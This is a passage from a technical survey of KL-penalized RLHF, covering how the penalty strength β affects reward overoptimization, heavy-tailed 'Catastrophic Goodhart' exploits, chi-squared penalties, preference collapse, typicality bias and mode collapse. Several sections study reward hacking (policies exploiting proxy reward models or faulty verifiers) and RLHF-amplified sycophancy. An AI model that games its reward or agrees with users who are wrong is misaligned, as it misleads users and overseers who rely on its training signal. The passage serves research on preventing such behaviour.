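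### Does the penalty do more than stop training early?

Gao and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning with several values of β. A larger β made the policy's KL level off sooner. At any given KL, the penalized policies had a higher proxy reward than the unpenalized ones but no measurable advantage in gold reward. Theory predicts the higher proxy reward, since π* has the highest proxy reward of any policy at its KL. The lack of a gold reward advantage suggests that the extra proxy reward brought no real improvement. They concluded that the penalty affects gold reward in the same way as early stopping.

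The paper warns that this finding may be particularly sensitive to training settings. The experiments use PPO, which also limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version of itself. This slows the policy's drift from the reference model even without a KL penalty (β = 0).

A penalty that only stops training early can still be useful, because training might otherwise go on too long. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used a similar setup, with a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The reference policy had a true reward of 16.4. Training without a penalty lowered this to 9.2, while training with the best KL coefficient raised it to 16.8.

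*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) varied β for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model that summarizes Reddit posts. A larger β kept the policy at a lower KL but also restricted its exploration. A method that suppresses updates where the reward model is unreliable reached a higher gold reward than any of the penalties. The paper's explanation is that this method controls the direction in which the policy moves, whereas the penalty controls how far it moves. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), two different algorithms trained at many values of β produced nearly the same curve of reward against KL. The reward plotted was the reward model's own score, so the curve can't show where quality peaks.

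A constant β may not be the best choice either. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divided β by 2 in the second round of training, by 3 in the third, and so on. This did notably better than a fixed β, though not as well as replacing the reference after each round.

If an automatic check makes no mistakes, the proxy is the true reward, and the conflict disappears because a reward's covariance with itself can't be negative. The target keeps improving as β falls, although *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) implies that it never gives failures zero probability while β is positive. Penalties in this setting are usually weak. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) cites 0.04 as a common value and uses β = 1 as a stress test. If the check does make mistakes, the penalty has the same weakness as with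 a reward model. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that the penalty limits how much the policy changes but does not distinguish correct accepted answers from incorrect ones. The penalty guarantees a low rate of exploiting the checker only if the reference rarely exploits it and the policy stays close to the reference.

Results at a few values of β can mislead about other values. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong, need not rise or fall steadily as the penalty weakens, because a few rare answers with very high rewards can dominate. Suppose half of the reference's answers correct a user's mistake and receive a reward of 1. The other half agree with the user, and 99% of these receive 0.5 while 1% receive 3. The share of answers that agree falls from 50% under the reference to 40% under the target at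 β = 1, then rises to 97% at β = 0.25. Someone who tested only β values of 1 or more would wrongly conclude that weakening the penalty always reduces sycophancy.

### The same hump without a reward model

Direct methods such as DPO have no separate reward model to exploit, but their results follow a similar curve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC) and seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. As the KL grew, the win rate rose and then fell, much as it did when others varied β for DPO on general instructions.

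With a weak penalty, the 6.9-billion-parameter models usually did best after seeing only a quarter of the data, and further training made them worse. The smallest models drifted farthest from the reference model and got worse almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fit the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in √KL fit about as well, so the results are better evidence that win rates rise and then fall as KL grows than that Gao's exact formula is correct.

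A strong penalty did not prevent models from relying on superficial features such as response length. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well a response's length alone predicted its implicit reward, and found that it did so best in small models and under tight KL budgets. They suggest that a model with little room to change relies on the simplest features of the preference data.

### How much drift the data can support

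If the proxy's errors cause the decline, better data should allow a weaker penalty. Gao's team saw this but found no clean formula for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit from a simplified model in which the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the gain in true reward is at most

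σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } ),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the data can do no more than identify the best of those. Once K passes ln(1 + 2pM), further drift can't raise this limit. Ten times as much data therefore supports only about 2.3 more nats.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak true reward depends on the amount of data. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true reward and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak true reward, a curve in ln M explained 99.0%, and a curve in √M explained 80.3%. These fits clearly show slow growth but hardly distinguish √(ln M) from ln M. The results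 for the larger proxies favored √(ln M) more clearly. The experiment selected or reweighted samples from the reference model instead of training a policy, so the results leave out the imperfections of actual reinforcement learning.

### Imitating another β without retraining

Finding a good β usually means training one model for each value. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, avoid most of this expense by adjusting the penalty while the model writes. The ratio of the target to the reference is exp(r/β)/Z. Raising it to a power λ gives exp(λr/β) times a constant, which is the factor for a penalty of β/λ. So the target at the new strength is

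π*_(β/λ)(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · ( π*_β(y) / π_ref(y) )^λ.

For the three answers in the earlier example, the target probabilities at β = 1 were 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. Setting λ = 4 changes them to 0.004, 0.08 and 0.91, which is exactly the target at β = 0.25, and the calculation doesn't use the rewards.

For real responses, the rescaling would require a sum over every possible text. Liu's team therefore applies the rule to one token at a time. A language model first computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible next token, and a function called softmax converts these scores into probabilities. The method mixes the logits of the two models:

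next-token probabilities = softmax( λ · h_tuned + (1 − λ) · h_ref ).

Setting λ = 0 gives the reference model, and setting λ = 1 gives the tuned model. Values above 1 extrapolate to a weaker penalty than the one used in training.

The token-by-token version is an approximation, and it can be a poor one. Suppose the reference gives two openings equal probability. The first always leads to a reward of 1, while the second leads to a reward of 2 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. At β = 0.25, the exact target gives the second opening a probability of 85%, because from there it almost always reaches the reward of 2. Mixing the reference with the β = 1 target at λ = 4 gives that opening only 12%, because the mixture uses each opening's average prospects at β = 1, where a reward of 2 is still unlikely.

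The approximation worked well in experiments. Liu and colleagues trained a summarizer at β = 0.1, used the method to imitate values from 0.2 down to 0.01, and trained a separate model at each of these values. Another language model, PaLM 2, judged summaries of 1,000 test posts. The mixed and retrained models had similar win rates, even for λ above 1, and with both methods a penalty weaker than 0.1 gave better results. In a simpler test, which rewarded only summaries of a certain length, the two kinds of model also produced summaries of similar length. Summary quality fell as the length reward rose.

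The method also makes overoptimization easy to see. In one demonstration, a model had to rewrite arguments for and against forgiving student debt without adding anything. At λ = 0.011 the output included an invented claim about low-income borrowers, at λ = 2 it kept to the arguments given, and at λ = 5 it repeated them word for word with stray characters inserted. Running two models doubles the time and memory needed to generate text, so Liu's team suggests using the method to find promising values of β and then retraining only at those values.

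### When no value of β protects

All of this assumes that some β gives a good result. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this assumption can fail. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and the outcome depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare under the reference model. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0.

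If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference and has a finite average, then for any reward M and any KL ε, however small, some policy has an average reward above M and a KL below ε. Such a policy can be constructed by taking the reference and shifting a little probability onto responses with very high rewards. The table shows this construction for a heavy-tailed reward and a light-tailed one.

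| Chance of a reward above x under the reference | Change made by the policy | Gain in average reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/x³ (heavy) | 1% of responses exceed 1,000 | 15 | 0.15 |
| 1/x³ (heavy) | 0.001% exceed 1,000,000 | 15 | 0.0003 |
| e^(−x) (light) | 1% exceed 1,000 | 10 | 9.9 |
| e^(−x) (light) | 0.001% exceed 1,000,000 | 10 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can choose rarer and more extreme responses and get the same gain in proxy reward while the KL approaches zero. With the light tail, the KL stays near 10 nats. If the true reward is light-tailed, the gain in true reward must shrink to zero along with the KL, so the policy ends up with a huge proxy reward but is no better than the reference. With a heavy-tailed proxy, the penalized objective has no upper limit however large β is, and π* doesn't exist because the constant Z in its formula is infinite.

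The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Many other kinds of policy also score highly, and Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL would more likely both grow during training. They consider the danger greater when developers adjust β to hold the KL at a fixed target, as Ziegler's team did. In their simple model of this case, a policy can raise its proxy reward without adding KL by making its exploits more extreme, but only if it also exploits less often or lets the quality of its responses fall. Once the average reward is large, the policy gains much more proxy reward if it lets quality fall than if it exploits less often.

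A reward with an upper limit can't have this problem, so the theorem doesn't apply to pass/fail checks. Any model with a limited response length also has a largest possible reward, so in practice the problem depends on whether the scores look heavy-tailed over the range a policy can reach. Kwa's team tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 responses from Llama 7B Chat, the larger model's scores had a roughly normal distribution, which is light-tailed. On random tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked normal, but the larger model's were ambiguous.

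They then searched for the token sequences that the larger model scores highest. The best one they found scored only 1.9 above Llama's average and was extremely improbable. Using it in 1% of responses would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible text, so more extreme scores may exist. Some rewards, such as a trading agent's profits, are naturally heavy-tailed. Capping them would remove the agent's incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses.

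Light tails alone don't guarantee a good outcome. If the error is also independent of the true reward, exp(r/β) splits into one factor for each, and the distribution of true reward under π* is the same as if the proxy had been perfect. Drift toward high errors still increases the KL divergence, but quality never falls as β shrinks. Quality does fall in Gao's curves, so if the tails are light, the error must depend on the true reward in practice. Kwa's team gives an example where the error averages zero at every level of quality but varies widely for mediocre responses and not at all for very good or very bad ones. Selecting the highest scores then yields mediocre responses.

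### Replacing KL with chi-squared

The KL penalty is vulnerable to rare exploits because it averages the logarithm of π/π_ref, which grows slowly. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

χ²(π‖π_ref) = E[ π(y)/π_ref(y) ] − 1, with y drawn from π.

For the two heavy-tailed policies in the table, chi-squared is about 100,000 and 100 million, so it grows as the KL goes to zero. No policy can raise the average of any reward by more than σ · √χ², where σ is the reward's standard deviation under the reference. When σ is finite, a policy therefore can't gain a large amount of reward while keeping chi-squared near zero. With an even heavier tail, such as 1/x^1.5, σ is infinite and the same construction works against a chi-squared penalty too.

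Laidlaw and colleagues use this divergence to turn a correlation into a guarantee. If the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of c under the reference, then, measuring both gains in standard deviations,

true gain ≥ ( proxy gain − √( (1 − c²) · χ² ) ) / c.

With c = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375. The bound also suggests setting the strength of a penalty on √χ² to √(1 − c²) times the proxy's standard deviation. A developer would still need some measurements of the true reward to estimate c.

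Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, add a chi-squared penalty to DPO by changing one line of code. They replace ln(π/π_ref) in the DPO loss with π/π_ref + ln(π/π_ref) and cap extreme values. This corresponds to penalizing chi-squared and KL together. With chi-squared alone, the best policy can give some responses zero probability, which breaks the derivation of the loss. They prove that the resulting policy is competitive with any other policy that the reference's samples cover well. For ordinary DPO, the amount of data needed depends on the worst-covered policy the network could represent. They also construct a case in which DPO either overoptimizes or stays too close to the reference at every β.

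The combined penalty also makes the prior much harder to override, so it restrains rare good answers as strongly as rare exploits. Suppose the reference gives the only good answer one time in a million, and that answer has a reward of 1 while all others have 0. At β = 0.1, the KL target makes the good answer about 22,000 times as likely, while the combined penalty makes it only about 9 times as likely. To give it half the probability, β must be about 0.07 with the KL penalty and about 0.000002 with the combined one. Choosing β is no easier with the combined penalty, because the best value depends on quantities that Huang and colleagues do not know how to estimate from data. An average of ratios is also harder to estimate from samples than an average of logarithms, because a few responses can dominate it.

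For language models, the measured benefit of using a chi-squared penalty instead of a KL penalty is small so far. In Laidlaw's RLHF experiment, the best chi-squared penalty gave a true reward of 16.94, compared with 16.81 for the best KL penalty, a difference well within the spread of the KL runs across five seeds. The chi-squared results varied less between seeds, and the penalty worked over a wider range of coefficients.

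Penalizing differences in the situations an agent reaches, as well as in its actions, made a larger difference in Laidlaw's other environments, where the agent acts many times in a row. It helped with both KL and chi-squared divergence. In a simulation of insulin dosing, training with the usual KL penalty on actions gave a score of −73.4, slightly worse than the reference policy's −72.6. Penalizing situations and actions together raised the score to −48.9 with KL and −47.6 with chi-squared. For a model that writes one response and gets one score, this broader penalty is equivalent to penalizing actions alone. The two can differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, and the broader penalty requires training an additional network to estimate how far the agent's situations have shifted.

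## How the reference model's biases pass into the tuned model

β also affects how much of the reference model's bias remains after tuning. Suppose a question has two acceptable answers, A and B. The reference model gives A 90% of the time and B 10%, but people who compare the two prefer B 60% of the time. A reward model that fits these comparisons perfectly under the Bradley–Terry model scores B higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. By the log-odds formula, this gap raises B's odds from 1:9 to 1:6 at β = 1, so the target distribution still gives A 86% of the time. B becomes more likely than A only when β falls below about 0.18.

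The table shows B's share under the target for this question and for two others with the same 60-to-40 preference but different references.

| β | Reference gives B 10% | Reference gives B 50% | Reference gives B 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 60% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 69% | 95% |
| 0.156 | 60% | 93% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 86% | 98% | 99.8% |

No single β reproduces the 60-to-40 split on all three questions. At β = 0.156, the target matches it on the first question but gives B 93% on the second.

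### Preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls this an algorithmic bias because it remains even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly and training reaches the exact optimum. At β = 1, the target distribution multiplies the reward model's odds between two answers by the reference model's odds, so it matches the reward model's preferences only if the reference model gives both answers equal probability. Stopping training early can reduce the bias but can't remove it, because the target itself is biased. Replacing KL with another f-divergence, such as chi-squared, doesn't remove it either.

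In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, a minority view has almost no influence on the tuned model. If the reference never produces B, neither does the target, however many people prefer B. A very small reference probability has nearly the same effect. If the reference produces B once in 10,000 times and people prefer B by 90 to 10, the target at β = 1 produces B about once in 1,100 times.

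A small β can also make the tuned model collapse toward the majority preference. If the reference model is indifferent between two responses and β = 0.1, a 70-to-30 preference becomes a probability above 99% for the preferred response. Xiao and colleagues add that a β other than 1 may still be useful, because reward models often overfit the comparisons they are trained on and β can rescale their scores.

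To see how lopsided real reference models are, they drew two responses to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and computed the reference model's relative preference between them. This preference was close to 0 or 1 for most pairs, while the reward model's preferences were spread much more evenly. The smaller OPT-1.3B showed the same pattern. They suspect that differences in response length are part of the cause.

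That explanation also limits what we can conclude about opinions from the measurement. A one-line recommendation of tea and a full paragraph recommending tea differ enormously in probability but express the same view. The reference model generated both responses in each pair, so it can produce either one. To find out whether tuning stops the model from expressing a minority view, one would have to add up the probabilities of all the responses that express it.

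### A penalty that matches preferences

Xiao and colleagues then looked for a penalty that would remove the bias. They wanted the policy to give each response y a probability of exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r), which they call preference matching. For any two responses, the ratio of their probabilities under this policy equals the odds that people prefer the first to the second.

Suppose training maximizes the average of r(y) + R(π(y)) for some unknown function R. At the optimum, the derivative condition is

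r(y) + R(π) + π · R′(π) = constant.

A preference-matching policy has r(y) = ln π(y) + constant, so R must satisfy

R(π) + π · R′(π) = −ln π + constant.

The left side is the derivative of π · R(π). Integrating it gives R(π) = −ln π, plus terms that don't affect the optimum. The average of −ln π is the policy's entropy, so the only regularizer of this form that makes the policy match preferences is an entropy bonus with a weight of exactly 1.

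This bonus implies the same uniform prior as DPO without a reference and has the same weakness. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B this way, its perplexity reached 2,344, compared with about 7 under the usual KL penalty. A perplexity of 2,344 means that each token was about as hard to predict as a draw from 2,344 equally likely tokens. The gap was smaller for Llama-2-7B (7.15 against 5.48), but one of its sample outputs repeated the word "thank" over and over.

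Their solution again relies on the reference, using its probabilities to determine which text is natural. Only the entropy term applies where the reference's probability is at least some threshold τ, and the ordinary KL term applies below that. They tried thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Almost no response of normal length has a probability that high, so the experiments presumably apply the threshold to single tokens, whereas the proof concerns whole responses.

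The threshold also determines which minority answers benefit. If A and B in the first example were single tokens, τ = 0.1 would give B exactly its 60%. With τ = 0.3, B would fall below the threshold while A stayed above it, and A would get 87%, slightly more than under the ordinary penalty. The method therefore protects an answer only if the reference already gives it a substantial probability.

For the main experiments, the team used a public dataset of about 112,000 human comparisons. To measure mismatch, they compared the tuned model's preference between two responses with the reward model's preference between the same two. They computed the KL divergence of the first preference from the second and averaged it over test prompts. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B with τ = 0.3.

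| β | Mismatch, KL penalty | Mismatch, preference matching | Average length, KL penalty | Average length, preference matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.37 | 131 | 246 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.46 | 115 | 253 |
| 1 | 2.23 | 1.57 | 108 | 254 |

At β = 1 the mismatch fell by about 29%, and the largest fall for OPT-1.3B was 41%. The policy improved by this measure, but large mismatches remain. Responses also became about twice as long, which complicates a comparison based on the probabilities of whole responses. Entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79 at β = 1, which is odd because the method rewards entropy. The test also compares the policy with a reward model, not with the opinions of any actual population.

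### Should a model mirror the split of opinion?

A model's answers may not need to split in the same proportions as people's opinions. If 60% of people prefer B, a model that always answers B gives 60% of them the answer they prefer, while one that answers B 60% of the time does so for only 52%. On a factual question, disagreement among raters may mean that some of them are wrong, and the model should give the right answer every time.

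Xiao and colleagues accept the point about facts and ask for matching only where the answer depends on opinion or taste. Their example is a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, where it matters whether customers prefer one by 90 to 10 or by 80 to 20. But a manager who asks once would learn more from an answer that states the split than from a recommendation drawn at random in the right proportion. Matching matters most when many samples stand in for a population, as in a simulated survey.

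A better reply to the objection doesn't assume that the model should match the split in people's preferences. In the first example, the target at β = 1 answers B 14% of the time, so only 43% of people get the answer they prefer. Always following the majority or matching the split would each give more people their preferred answer. One can reasonably argue for answering B 60% or 100% of the time, but the 14% comes from the reference model's tendencies, which nobody chose as a standard for this question.

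### When raters prefer typical text

So far the reward has been free of the reference's preferences. It may not be, because people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this tendency typicality bias and use the reference model's own log-probability to measure how typical a text is. Leaving out a term that depends only on the prompt, the reward becomes

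r(y) = r_true(y) + α · ln π_ref(y),

where α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for the target distribution gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp( r_true(y)/β ).

The reference now appears with an exponent above 1, which makes its likely responses even more likely. Suppose three jokes are equally funny and the reference gives them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. With an unbiased reward, the target would keep these probabilities at any β. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 2 and the probabilities become 78%, 20% and 2%. Halving β raises the exponent to 3 and the first joke's probability to 89%.

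Weakening the penalty may not remove the reference's bias toward typical answers, because the reward also contains that bias. In the earlier example, if people judging quality alone would prefer B to A by 60 to 40 and α is 0.2, quality gives B a reward advantage of 0.41, but typicality gives A an advantage of 0.2 · ln 9, or 0.44. A therefore has the higher reward, and lowering β only increases its lead over B.

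To estimate the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, people tended to rate the response with the higher average log-probability per token under a base model as more helpful. The coefficient was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An increase of one standard deviation in average log-probability multiplied a response's odds of being rated more helpful by 1.42 to 1.47. When they used all 28,283 pairs and controlled for correctness, the coefficients were 0.46 and 0.49.

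Across four preference datasets, five base models gave the preferred response a higher likelihood than the rejected one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. One of the datasets, UltraFeedback, contains GPT-4's judgments, so the pattern isn't confined to human raters.

These coefficients can't be used directly as α in the formula, because they apply to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole response. For two responses of 100 tokens each, a coefficient of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to an α of 0.0057 on the total. At β = 0.1, the exponent would then be 1.057, not the 6.7 that results from inserting 0.57 directly. The smaller exponent can still have a noticeable effect. If the reference's log-probabilities for the two responses differ by 30 nats, the extra 0.057 multiplies the probability ratio between the likelier response and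 the other by about 5.5.

The effect may even reverse when responses differ in length, because people often prefer the longer answer, which usually has the lower total probability. Some of the measured bias may also be a legitimate preference, since two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and the clearer one may also be more predictable.

Collecting more comparisons wouldn't help if the bias is in the raters' judgments. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve their preference for conventional responses.

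### Recovering variety by asking for probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, a remedy that changes only the prompt. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. They reason that a model concentrated on its most typical output will answer a request for one joke with its most typical joke. When the request is for five jokes with probabilities, the most typical output is a set of different jokes with plausible probabilities, which can approximate the distribution the model learned in pretraining.

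Asked directly to name a US state, models kept answering California or Texas. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a distribution over states and averaged ten trials, the stated probabilities came close to the states' frequencies in a large pretraining corpus, with a KL divergence of 0.12. In creative writing, asking for a distribution raised a measure of semantic diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its level under direct prompting.

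One test of how much diversity verbalized sampling recovers used poem continuations from each training stage of Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter open model. The base model scored 45.4% on the diversity measure. With direct prompting, the score fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed around 30% at every stage, so the final DPO model kept about two thirds of the base model's diversity instead of a quarter.

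The same figures show that typicality bias in preference data can't explain most of the loss. With direct prompting, diversity fell by 24.6 points during SFT, before the model had seen any preference data, and by only 10 points during DPO. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that SFT can raise or lower diversity toward the target, depending on the model and dataset.

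It is less clear that verbalized sampling works because of the probabilities it asks for. Human judges rated the diversity of pairs of outputs from 1 to 4. Jokes scored 1.83 with direct prompting, 2.93 when the prompt asked for a plain list of jokes, and 3.01 with verbalized sampling. For poems the scores were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39, so the probabilities seem to have helped more with poems. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as a plain request for all possible answers, or worse. On a set of simple questions with up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 92.8% of the possible answers and the original verbalized prompt covered 77.6%.

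Even if a plain list works as well, the result matters for understanding tuning, because variety that a different prompt can bring out is still present in the weights. Tuning sharpens the distribution of responses to a particular request, but the model can retain a broad range of answers that it seldom gives when someone asks for just one.

### Biases that reward models inherit

A reward model is usually a language model with a new output layer, so it starts with biases from that language model's pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They had each one score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Of two reward models that the same developer trained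 on the same comparisons, the one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Llama gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom".

The difference held across 54 prompts. The team used a list of words that psychologists have sorted into agency (achievement and ability, for example) and communion (relationships with others). Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. When the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed. On average, five of the ten highest-scoring words for the Gemma-based models were about communion and none were about agency. For the Llama-based models, an average of 3.67 were about communion and 2.33 were about agency.

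To find the source of the difference, Christian and colleagues computed a DPO-style implicit reward, with one language model as the reference and another as the tuned policy. They weighted the log-ratio by the average of the two models' probabilities so that tokens unlikely under both models didn't dominate. The reward that would turn a small Gemma model into a small Llama model ranked "Freedom" first of 85,517 tokens and "Love" second from last. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 combinations of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size. The models' log-probabilities showed the same division between agency and communion before instruction tuning.

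They then trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, using identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed, and then leveled off about a third of the way through training without closing. Larger datasets reduced the gap further, and it largely disappeared with roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. In a follow-up with a third family, Qwen, the gap remained after 100,000. Another team's reward models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that team used a method designed to preserve the base model's language abilities.

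The ten existing reward models also differed in how they ranked words about authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity, but the training experiments followed only agency and communion. Christian and colleagues measured single-word answers and trained no policies, so their study doesn't show how much of the difference would reach a chat model. By the formula, that depends on the size of the score differences relative to β, but most of the results are about ranks. They cite concurrent work by Sonia Murthy and colleagues that followed value trade-offs through RLHF. There too, the choice of base model had an effect that shrank during training but didn't disappear.

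The inherited bias matters most when the policy and the reward model come from the same base model, as in InstructGPT. A preference from pretraining can then influence the tuned model in two ways, through π_ref and through r. Changing the penalty or the reference would address only the influence through π_ref.

### Tracing a tuned model's biases to pretraining

A bias in a finished model could come from pretraining, the tuning data, or chance. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated these sources by tuning two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two datasets, with three random seeds per combination. The datasets were Tulu-2, a collection of conversations, and Flan, a collection of language tasks.

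They tested the resulting models for 32 cognitive biases, such as the framing effect, in which a treatment with a 90% survival rate seems better than one with a 10% mortality rate. Each test compared a model's answers to a neutral prompt with its answers to a prompt designed to trigger the bias, and gave a score from −1 to 1. The scores varied somewhat with the random seed, so they averaged the scores over seeds.

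Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same tuning data. Itzhak and colleagues measured this with a silhouette score, which is near 1 when groups are compact and well separated and near 0 when they overlap. The score was 0.104 when they grouped models by base model, 0.028 by tuning data, and 0.014 at random, so even the base-model groups overlapped a lot. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned on shared datasets showed the same pattern. The base models in the first comparison, OLMo and T5, also differ in architecture, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining text.

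Some biases hardly existed before tuning. The table gives scores for the original models and the versions their developers tuned. The certainty effect is an excessive preference for sure outcomes. Belief bias means judging an argument by how believable its conclusion is rather than by its logic.

| Bias | OLMo, base | OLMo, tuned | T5, base | T5, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
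| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

Only one of the six base-model scores differed significantly from zero, while all six tuned scores did. For valid arguments, tuning pushed the two models in opposite directions. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the datasets, most OLMo versions still had negative scores for the certainty effect and for belief bias on valid arguments, and most T5 versions still had positive ones. The tuning data alone therefore does not explain the direction of these biases. The researchers conclude that pretraining leaves a latent bias that tuning exposes. But they did not measure this latent bias separately, so the results fit equally well with the view that tuning creates the bias and the base model determines its direction. The tuning data also had some influence, more visibly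 in OLMo than in T5.

Neither description matches how the penalized objective passes on a bias. The formula for π* reweights preferences that already appear in the reference's answers, and a reference with a bias score of zero has no such preference to reweight. These models were also tuned by supervised training with no KL penalty. The experiment is therefore evidence that the starting weights influence what a model learns from new data, which would remain true if developers dropped the penalty or chose a different reference. A more direct test would be to pretrain the same model on different text and then tune each version identically, which Itzhak and colleagues considered but judged too costly. Tice and colleagues took roughly that approach with text about AI, and its effects lasted through later training.

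## How much diversity the objective asks for

A tuned model may give only one or two kinds of good answer even though its reference model could produce many. Researchers call this mode collapse, where a mode is one kind of good answer, such as one of several correct proofs of a theorem. It can happen because the target distribution π* is itself narrow, or because π* is varied but training fails to reach it. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the target is usually narrow. They say that under common settings, even perfect optimization would give a policy that concentrates on a single region of high reward.

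### What the target does to two good answers

Suppose the reference model gives two answers the same probability, and one earns 0.1 more reward. By the log-odds formula, the target distribution at β = 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer 2.7 times as likely as the other. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common value, it is about 10^43 times as likely.

A factor of 10^43 is also less extreme for long text, because it corresponds to 100 nats, and two responses of a few hundred tokens can easily differ by that much under the reference. The greater worry is that small reward gaps are often noise. If a reward model scores two equally good stories 2.30 and 2.31, the target at β = 0.001 makes the higher-scoring one 22,000 times as likely as the other.

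With a pass/fail reward, the optimal policy keeps correct answers in the same proportions as the reference model at every β, so lowering β doesn't change a rare proof's share of the correct answers. Penalizing the forward KL to the reference, KL(π_ref‖π), doesn't change it either, because the optimal policy still multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that depends only on the reward.

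When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β determines which answer wins. GX-Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two high-reward modes. One has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference, and the other has a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. They are equally likely under the target when the reward gap equals β times the gap in log-probability:

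β = (1.0 − 0.75) / (5.95 − 4.05) ≈ 0.132.

The table shows how the target divides probability between these two answers, leaving out all others.

| β | Share of the answer with reward 0.75 | Share of the answer with reward 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.15 | 56% | 44% |
| 0.132 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 35% | 65% |
| 0.05 | 4% | 96% |

When GX-Chen and colleagues trained policies on this problem, the preferred answer changed somewhere between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10, as the formula predicts. When β is below about 0.06, the lower-reward answer gets less than a tenth of the two answers' combined probability.

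In real text, each mode contains many wordings, and the target multiplies a mode's share by the average of exp(r/β) over its wordings. This favors modes whose rewards vary more. Suppose two modes have normally distributed rewards with the same average but standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2. The more variable mode gains a factor of about 4.5 over the other at β = 0.1, and about 400 at β = 0.05.

### Raising the reward of unlikely good answers

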